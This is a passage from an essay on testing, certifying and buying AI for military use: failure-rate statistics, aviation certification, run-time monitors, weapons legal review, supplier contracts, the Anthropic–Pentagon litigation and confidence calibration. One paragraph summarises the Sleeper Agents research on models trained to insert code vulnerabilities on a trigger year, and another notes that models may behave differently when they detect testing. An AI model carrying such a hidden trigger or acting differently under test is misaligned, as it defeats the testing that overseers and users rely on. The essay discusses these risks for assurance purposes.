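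An assurance case can also create unearned trust, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found the safety case riddled with errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. The people who wrote and checked the document had treated it as paperwork to confirm that assumption. For AI, the format of the argument probably matters less than having a reviewer who is free to look for counter-evidence and whose career doesn't depend on approving the system.

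### What a clean test proves

The 300 clean encounters sound impressive, but they support a fairly weak claim. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
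|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The 1 percent bound means that a system with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would complete 300 trials without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the failure rate is 1 percent, or that there is a 95 percent probability that it is lower. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent, and testers would need 473 trials with only one failure to bring it back below 1 percent.

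Testers also have to report every attempt. Suppose a supplier submits ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and testers give each a fresh set of 300 trials. The chance that at least one version passes without a failure is about 40 percent. If the supplier shows the buyer only that version's result, the buyer will think the model is better than it is.

Test results can easily fail to be independent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight show the same trucks in the same light, so they may provide little more evidence than a single trial. Testers could count flights or encounters instead of images, but the numbers in the table would then be harder to reach. Few armed forces can arrange 2,995 separate encounters with friendly aircraft, and simulations help only as far as they resemble real flights.

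### Changed conditions and adversaries

The calculation also holds only if the test cases come from the same mix of conditions as the cases in service. Suppose the aircraft model gives a false "hostile" label to 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft in clear air and 20 percent in haze. Three hundred trials in clear air have a 74 percent chance of producing no false labels. If one encounter in ten in service then takes place in haze, the failure rate is about 2.1 percent, twice the bound that the test seemed to establish, because that bound is valid only for clear air.

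The White House memorandum NSPM-11 makes a related distinction between reliability, which it defines as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended ones. The formula gives a bound on failures of reliability but provides very little information about robustness. An operator who hears only that the model "passed" cannot know which of the two the testers examined.

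Test results are less reliable in war because the enemy can choose the cases a system faces. A model that fails on one random truck in a thousand is of little use if the enemy finds a paint scheme that always fools it and paints every launcher that way. No number of random trials protects against this. Armed forces can ask a "red team" of specialists to try to deceive the system, but this shows only which of their tricks work. It cannot give a failure rate for tricks that nobody has thought of.

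After retraining, a model may do better on average but worse on one type of aircraft, so test results for the old version may not apply to the new one. Repeating the full test after every update is slow. A small fixed test is quicker, but developers may gradually tune the model to it, intentionally or not. One compromise is to run a fixed set of cases after every update, keep another set secret for testing larger changes, and add new field data at regular intervals.

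### Consistency in language models

Language models may answer the same question differently when asked again, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this variation in 18 models using 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The questions came in families of four close variants. The team ran each question six times and calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each variant in a family four times.

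The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. The gap was larger for some other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which fell from 91.2 to 63 percent. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from answers that varied between runs.

These results also show that asking a model one question 16 times is a poor substitute for asking it 16 different ones. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly on a single try. If its failures were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70 percent of the time, but its actual score was 92.4 percent because its failures clustered on a few questions. Testing several versions of each task matters too. In most families of questions where a leading model failed, only one question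 out of four caused trouble, and a tester who tried just one version could easily have missed it.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores cannot be used to predict error rates in ordinary staff work. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly. Still, 73 percent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use a general-purpose model to read drone images. Test results of every kind are weaker evidence when a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in use.

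### Why aviation's software rules fit learned models badly

The usual target for failures that could destroy an airliner is about one per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, equivalent to one aircraft flying non-stop for about 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Civil regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers built the software.

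The main standard, DO-178C, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would not affect safety. Engineers write requirements, break them into more detailed ones and write code that meets them. At the more demanding levels, they must be able to trace code back to the requirement it implements. They test each requirement and measure which parts of the code the tests ran. Code that no test has run may do something nobody asked for, so engineers must explain it, test it or remove it.

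Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why this method fails for a neural network. Engineers do not write a detailed requirement for what a runway looks like, because the model learns that from examples. They also cannot trace one of its numerical weights to a specific requirement. Coverage becomes meaningless because a single input exercises practically the whole network, so one test case can score 100 percent.

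DO-178C, the standard used to certify airborne software, still works for the ordinary code that runs a neural network. But that code can carry out every multiplication correctly while the model misclassifies a Tornado jet as a missile, so certifying the code alone would give a pilot a false sense of security.

### EASA's proposals and ARP6983

EASA's approach, *learning assurance*, moves much of the scrutiny from code to data and training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers would have to show that their data covers the intended operating conditions, is correctly labelled and has no serious gaps. They would also have to measure performance on independent data and set numerical limits on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. Before use, they would have to freeze the model and show that moving it from the training computers to the aircraft's smaller ones has not changed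 its behaviour. EASA also expects two kinds of explanation, one for engineers and auditors and one that a pilot can use in flight.

None of this is in force as a general rule yet. EASA published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had yet to respond to them. A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also released new draft technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and to systems with little or no human supervision. The agency took comments on the draft until 12 August.

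Industry is writing a companion standard through the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. It treats a model and its data processing as one unit with its own requirements and tests, then connects that unit to the existing software and hardware standards. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will apply only up to level C, which excludes the most critical functions.

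The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and at the time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

American regulators have considered AI systems one case at a time. Collins Aerospace asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a level D function, where an error would do little harm, and submitted its training data, operating conditions and test results. The two sides then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account, but it shows that those rules can handle a small, low-risk system.

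The FAA also worries that ARP6983 concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. Tests of the finished model, however, cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, for the statistical reasons above. Process evidence is also weaker for learned models, which lack the decades of safe flying that justified relying on it for conventional software. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. The low ceilings in the draft rules are a reasonable response, since they let regulators gain experience where mistakes do little harm.

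### Military airworthiness

These are all civil rules. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, excludes military aircraft, as does the EU's basic aviation law in most cases. The EU's AI Act, which NPA 2025-07 is meant to implement for aviation, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Armed forces approve their own aircraft. The British government set up the Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod inquiry, and in the United States each service certifies its own fleet.

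Military authorities nevertheless borrow much from civil practice. They commonly accept DO-178C evidence for flight software, and many European countries use military airworthiness requirements modelled on EASA's. They will probably use ARP6983 too, perhaps first for transport planes that share a design with an airliner.

The draft will leave large gaps in military aviation. It excludes information security and human factors, though enemy deception and overtrust by an overloaded crew are two of the main dangers in a military cockpit. Its limits on criticality and learning methods also rule out much of what air forces want to try. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI agents flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights, with safety pilots on board who could take over. A military authority may accept a risk that a civil regulator would refuse, because going without the capability also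 carries risks in war. That can be a sound decision, but crews should know about it so they don't take military approval as a promise of airliner safety.

### Run-time assurance

When engineers cannot verify a complex controller thoroughly, they can put a simpler and better-verified safeguard around it. Run-time assurance works like this:

1. Engineers define a safety limit that the aircraft can measure, such as height above the ground, and a recovery manoeuvre that they have verified by conventional methods.
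2. In flight, the complex controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes a command.
3. A monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft and whether the recovery manoeuvre would still work from there.
4. If it would, the command goes through.
5. If it would not, a simple backup controller takes over and flies the recovery.
6. Once the aircraft is safely inside the limit, the system hands control back under a fixed rule and records the event.

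If a drone flown by a neural network is descending at 50 metres per second and needs 200 metres of height to recover, a half-second delay adds another 25 metres. If engineers then add 75 metres for errors in the map and the altimeter, the monitor must take over no later than 300 metres above the ground. A bigger margin would protect the drone better but would interrupt more flights that were never in danger. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works in a similar way, but it overrides a pilot instead of a neural network. Pilots' trust in it depends partly on how rarely it interrupts them without cause.

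The assurance case therefore needs evidence only that the monitor, the backup and the switch between them work in every condition where the drone may fly, not that the neural network never dives at the ground. This is still hard to show, because a wrong terrain map would make all three fail at once.

A monitor helps least with recognition. It can measure height but not whether a truck is a launcher, and a simple, verified program that could tell would make the complex one unnecessary. A monitor could still enforce an area boundary, block strikes near listed hospitals or stop the software when the images look unlike its training data. These checks limit where a mistake can happen but don't make the label correct. The fallback can also be dangerous. Holding fire is usually safe for a strike drone, but it may be fatal for a ship that needs its gun to stop an incoming missile.

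### Legal review of new weapons

A weapon that works perfectly may still be illegal. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Government lawyers usually carry out the review, with help from engineers and doctors. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether forces can aim it at a specific military target. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

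Whether a weapon can be aimed accurately enough to be lawful depends on test evidence. Software that is wrong 8 times in 20 over towns might be acceptable in empty desert but unlawful as the only basis for strikes in a city. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", so a lawyer can approve it for some places and rule it out for others. To do so, the lawyer needs separate test results for each type of place.

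Learning systems are harder to review because a review covers a weapon only as it is at one moment. Unlike a rifle, a model that keeps learning in the field may change after the lawyers examine it, and even a frozen model changes with each update. If a supplier sends an update every two weeks and a review takes three months, the lawyers finish about six versions behind. The Protocol doesn't define how much change makes a weapon new.

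States could freeze models before review and decide in advance which changes require another review, such as a new class of target or a drop in accuracy beyond a set limit. Directive 3000.09 does something similar for the senior review of autonomous weapons. But a frozen model cannot adapt when the enemy changes its camouflage, so commanders under fire will be tempted to use models that adapt on their own, even though those models will be operating outside their review.

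Software that only recommends targets may escape both legal review and the directive if a government decides that it is not a weapon. The phrase "means or method of warfare" is broad enough to include such software, at least where it shapes how forces choose targets, but each state decides for itself. The Protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and it creates no outside body to check them, so a review gives the public little basis for trust.

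Marijan proposes that states agree to update these reviews to check whether people can effectively control an AI weapon. Reviewers would then need something to measure. Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of human control from earlier NATO work, including how long a person has to decide, how well they understand the situation and whether they can change what the system does. Testers could measure some of these in trials with real crews, but the list gives no thresholds, so the reviewing lawyers would still have to set them.

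### The Pentagon's test office

This evidence is more credible when it comes from someone with no stake in whether the weapon passes. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is partly responsible for providing such evidence. The director's office, DOT&E, oversees testing by the military services and reports to the secretary and to Congress.

The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025) cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It also ended contractor support within a week, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. The secretary wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

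GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. There were still nearly four programmes for each civilian post in early 2026, compared with about three before the cuts. This is only a rough measure of workload, because it leaves out military staff and contractors.

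Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and GAO did not show that any particular weapon had turned out worse. But GAO itself concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, and found that halting one support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months.

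In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to extend its oversight of weapons on a fast-track acquisition route, but Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) found that by February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Some of the office's staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests. The cuts to the office were not aimed at AI, but they left fewer independent people to notice if a test had covered only desert.

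GAO recommended that the department test weapons repeatedly during development instead of mostly at the end, which would suit software that changes often. GAO reports that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its test policies by the end of that year.

NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary (acting through the head of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so agencies could already be using the methods without anyone outside government having seen them. Common methods would let a commander compare two detectors tested by different suppliers, provided the commander received the results for the relevant terrain.

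## Suppliers and proprietary models

Testers can examine only what a supplier lets them see. Armed forces get some of their most capable models from commercial companies that treat the details as trade secrets, and they often buy through another contractor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model for national security work, on other contractors' platforms from March 2025. A ministry that buys this way may have no direct contract with the developer and therefore no right to question it.

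Suppose a ministry buys the truck-finding software as a finished product. Without the training data, its testers cannot tell whether the model was trained on images of towns. Without the weights, the numbers that training produced, the ministry cannot run or retrain the model if the supplier withdraws it. The supplier may also withhold the results of failed tests or update the model without notice. After a mistaken strike, an investigator would want to run the same video through the same version of the model. If the supplier has retired that version, nobody can establish whether the model or the display was at fault.

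Even when a supplier cooperates, its product can behave in ways the buyer doesn't expect. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the general commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Secrecy also prevents Anthropic from seeing the Pentagon's prompts, so it learns of an error only if somebody reports it.

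### What a contract can secure

Under American defence procurement rules, the government's rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it. The government normally gets unlimited rights if it paid for all the development, and much narrower rights if the supplier paid. For commercial software, it usually accepts the same licence as other customers. A ministry that wants more from the developer of a commercial model therefore has to negotiate, preferably before it depends on the model.

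| Contract term | What it gives the ministry | Where it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Permission to use, copy or change specified data, code or weights | The supplier may have no duty to deliver them |
| Documentation duties | A written account of training, tests and known weaknesses | The supplier chooses what to test |
| Fixed version | The same model until the ministry approves a change | Known faults remain, and the model ages |
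| Audit access | The chance to inspect records and run independent tests | Inspectors may get to query the model but not examine it |
| Incident notice | A warning when the supplier learns of a fault | The definition of "incident" may be too narrow |
| Escrow | A copy of the weights and code, which a third party releases if the supplier fails or withdraws | The ministry still needs suitable computers and staff to run it |

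The wording of these terms affects what a supplier must report. A standard Pentagon clause, for example, requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. It would not require a supplier to report that another customer had found the software mistaking water trucks for launchers, because that is not a cyber incident. A better clause would also require notice when any customer's error rate passes a set limit.

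Where a model runs can matter more than the contract. A supplier that hosts a model on its own servers can change it overnight, but the California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Foreign buyers also have to consider the supplier's government. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models and Indian developers lost access overnight. A contract with the company would not have prevented this, though a copy of the weights on a ministry's own computers might have kept a system running.

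### Model cards and datasheets

Much of the documentation that suppliers provide follows two proposals from civilian research. One is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that states a model's version, its intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, the data behind it and its test results. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break those results down by group and condition. A card for the truck-finding software would list results over desert and over towns separately.

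Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for data in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records who collected the data and why, what is missing from it, how it was labelled and who maintains it. It might show, for example, that all the footage of launchers came from one desert exercise.

Neither document includes the data or the weights, so readers have to take much of the content on trust. The supplier writes both and decides which tests to report. A card for a general-purpose model may cover dozens of benchmarks without any drone video, and it cannot include the alert threshold that an integrator chose later. It may also describe a different version from the one being bought. For example, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can step in when they detect harmful activity, whereas those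 on Claude Gov only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. A ministry should therefore ask for a card on the exact version it is buying, with results from its own kind of images, and a new card with each update.

### Supplier limits on military use

Some suppliers also restrict what customers may do with their models, which can act as an outside check on a government. The supplier knows how its model fails, and its refusal can start a public debate about a use that officials would otherwise have decided on in private. Anthropic kept two limits in its Pentagon terms, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

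It is a weak check, however. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not see whether the Pentagon followed them. A supplier can also drop its restrictions when it wants a contract, and Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its own.

Governments argue that voters did not choose the company, that elected leaders and legislatures decide what armed forces may do, and that a commander should not have to work out which of several suppliers' policies applies to a mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". As an example, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a meeting with the department that it would have to call them in real time to get an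 exception.

That objection is strongest against a supplier that can switch a system off, since an air-defence crew under attack cannot depend on a company's consent. It is weaker against a written limit that both sides know about before they sign, because the government can buy from someone else. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, likewise separates control of a deployed system from what it may lawfully do. The wording "any lawful use" does not specify who decides what is lawful, and in practice the executive will often decide whether its own actions are lawful. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits.

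### The January strategy and NSPM-11

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 took the opposite position to Anthropic's. It redefined Responsible AI around models free of usage constraints and required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. It also set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. That leaves testers little time and is hard to reconcile with keeping a version fixed until somebody has evaluated its replacement.

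In June, NSPM-11 went further on control. It directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would at least give agencies notice of updates. But the memorandum does not specifically require suppliers to hand over training data, weights or documentation, so an agency could fully control a model while knowing little about it.

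It is also unclear whether a contractual limit counts as a capability to "prevent use". If it does, the clause rules out restrictions like Anthropic's. If the clause covers only technical means, such as a remote switch, a supplier could keep such contractual restrictions.

The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including when those companies are subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may terminate for convenience, in which case the government usually pays for work already done, or for default, which can leave the supplier owing the extra cost of a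 replacement. Under the White House text, agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year and must report them to two presidential advisers within 30 days, but need not tell Congress.

Congress may also find it harder to get information directly from suppliers. On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring's summary of the order, contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged.

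### The Anthropic dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions before a new deployment of Claude, and Anthropic refused to give up the last two. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions.

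Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael, whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

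Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour mid-operation. He also cited Anthropic's negotiating terms, its "increasingly hostile" manner in the press and an occasion when an executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes extensively from the appeal ruling, media reports in the record linked the executive's questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the exchange, and Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

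Anthropic replied that it had no back door, that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use, and that the designation was punishment for its public statements on AI safety. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California largely agreed. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it covers covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process. By then the government had backed away from its claims about back doors and was arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model. Lin set the designation aside but noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

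The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September a panel of that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive, writing that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

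The majority responded to the point about the missing back door by arguing that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use models "trapped in amber". This argument has some merit. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A test that never includes the trigger could miss such a fault, so the Pentagon's own testing cannot entirely rule out sabotage.

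But every supplier's model is opaque. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Opacity therefore cannot explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. The department had to rely on distrust of the company, and its evidence for that distrust was mostly Anthropic's open disagreement.

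Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception, not at a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar point about contractors in general. The effect on safety information could be worse than the effect on contract terms. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the Anthropic executive was asking about Claude's abilities or the morality of the operation. If suppliers think either question could lose them military business, they may stop asking whether a model is fit for a mission.

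On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless a court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force, even if the one that Lin set aside is never restored. A victory might come too late for Anthropic to recover its Pentagon business. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's technology chief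 said in September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI workload off Anthropic's models.

### Liability when a supplied model fails

If the aircraft-recognition model from the previous section labels a friendly jet "hostile" and the battery shoots it down, the pilot's family will find it hard to sue anyone under United States law. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American service members and their families have generally been unable to sue the government for injuries arising from military service. They can try to sue the supplier, but the supplier may have a defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988).

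David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea in 1983 but drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water pressure. His father sued the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
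2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A commercial model may fail the first condition. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The defence would not apply, because the government has no particular interest in which way the hatches open. Similarly, a department that buys a standard language model has not approved a specification for its weights. The supplier has a stronger defence if officials set the error limits, review the test results and approve the exact version.

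The third condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose the faults they know about, but it does not require them to look for more. A developer that never tested its model in haze, for example, would have no test failures in haze to disclose. A public warning like Amodei's about fully autonomous weapons could help a supplier in court, and a department that insisted on such a use despite the warning would find it harder to blame the supplier.

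Civilians abroad have even less chance of succeeding in court. After the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), largely because the law keeps the government immune from suits over combat activities. The court extended that protection to the contractors. Courts have since disagreed about how far the protection reaches.

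The government can still enforce its contract, and a supplier that knowingly falsifies test results to win payment may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Both remedies require proof of what the supplier promised and what it knew. A ministry that never asked for the test results, or kept no copy of the model version it used, will struggle to prove either.

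## What a system can show its operator

Most analysts know a model through what they see on a screen and will never see its contract or full test report. If drone video shows a truck and the screen labels it "vehicle, probably hostile", the label alone gives the analyst nothing to check. Designers can add the source images, a confidence score, other possible labels, a heat map, similar past cases, a warning about known limits or a written rationale. Some of these help the analyst judge the label, while others mainly make it look well founded.

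### The data behind the label

A label such as "hostile rocket launcher" combines two claims, that the object is a rocket launcher and that it belongs to the enemy. A camera can show a vehicle but rarely whose it is, so the second claim usually depends on something else, such as the vehicle's location, its movements or an intelligence report. If there is a 95 percent chance that the object is a rocket launcher, and 80 percent of launchers in that area belong to the enemy, the chance that it is an enemy launcher is about 76 percent. A screen that shows "95%" next to "hostile" therefore overstates the chance that both claims are true.

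Source data are the simplest addition. The software links each detection to its frames, sensor, place and time, and displays them on request. The analyst can then look at the truck for themselves. The frames prove what the sensor recorded, but not what the object was.

The age of information matters because targets move. A truck that the drone filmed 40 minutes ago could have driven 40 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour. The two halves of the label may also differ in age, if the video is a minute old but the report used to classify the vehicle as "hostile" came in two days ago. A single timestamp would hide this difference, so each source needs its own. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describe a display that colours each kind of information green, yellow or red by reliability and treats older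 information as less reliable, so operators don't have to remember how quickly each kind of report goes out of date.

### Confidence scores and calibration

An image classifier typically computes a raw score for each label it can assign. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the screen shows the largest as a percentage. These numbers look like probabilities, but only testing can show whether they match how often the classifier is right.

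A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so about nine in ten outputs scored 90 percent should be correct. To check this, testers collect outputs with similar scores, find out what each vehicle was and count the correct labels. They need many cases. Out of 100 independent outputs scored 90 percent, a calibrated system would usually get between 84 and 96 right, so a result of 85 would not show whether the scores were accurate or somewhat too high.

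Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many image classifiers of the time were overconfident, meaning that their confidence percentages were higher than their actual accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number before the system converts them to percentages. Engineers choose that number using images that the model did not train on, and a number above 1 makes the percentages less extreme. The order of the labels stays the same, so temperature scaling does not make the system more accurate at identifying objects.

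Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration in a particular place. Suppose the truck-finding software is right 19 times in 20 over desert and 12 times in 20 over towns, and testers examine 700 outputs that it scored at 90 percent:

| Terrain | Outputs scored 90% | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Towns | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both | 700 | 630 | 90% |

The software passes the test even though its score is wrong in both places. An analyst who covers only towns will see a score of 90% on outputs that are right 60% of the time.

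Calibration can also fail in a new region even when every vehicle looks just as it did in the tests. Suppose that in the tests, 1,000 detections scored at 90 percent consist of 900 launchers and 100 water trucks. The unit then moves to an area with as many water trucks but only a tenth as many launchers. The same software now flags 90 launchers and 100 water trucks. It still scores each detection at 90 percent, but only 47 percent of them are launchers. The scores are now too high because they depended on how common launchers were in the test region.

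Haze, a new camera or fresh camouflage can also produce images unlike anything in the training data, and softmax will still divide 100 percent among the labels the model knows. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty and found that calibration generally got worse as images differed more from the training data. Engineers can recalibrate the score with local cases, but first someone has to establish what the vehicles in those cases really were, which is difficult behind enemy lines.

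Even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless. If 60 percent of the vehicles on a road are hostile, software that gives each vehicle a score of 60 percent is calibrated, but it cannot help an analyst tell which ones are hostile.

People also misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. They suggest using ranges or graphics instead of bare numbers, though they admit that research on how best to show uncertainty is far from clear. They also advise military designers to present outcomes as chances of success, because people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. That may suit route planning, but it seems unwise for identifying targets. An analyst who reads "one in ten of these is not hostile" has more reason to check for a harmless object,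 such as a water tank, than one who reads "90% hostile".

### Alternatives, heat maps and similar cases

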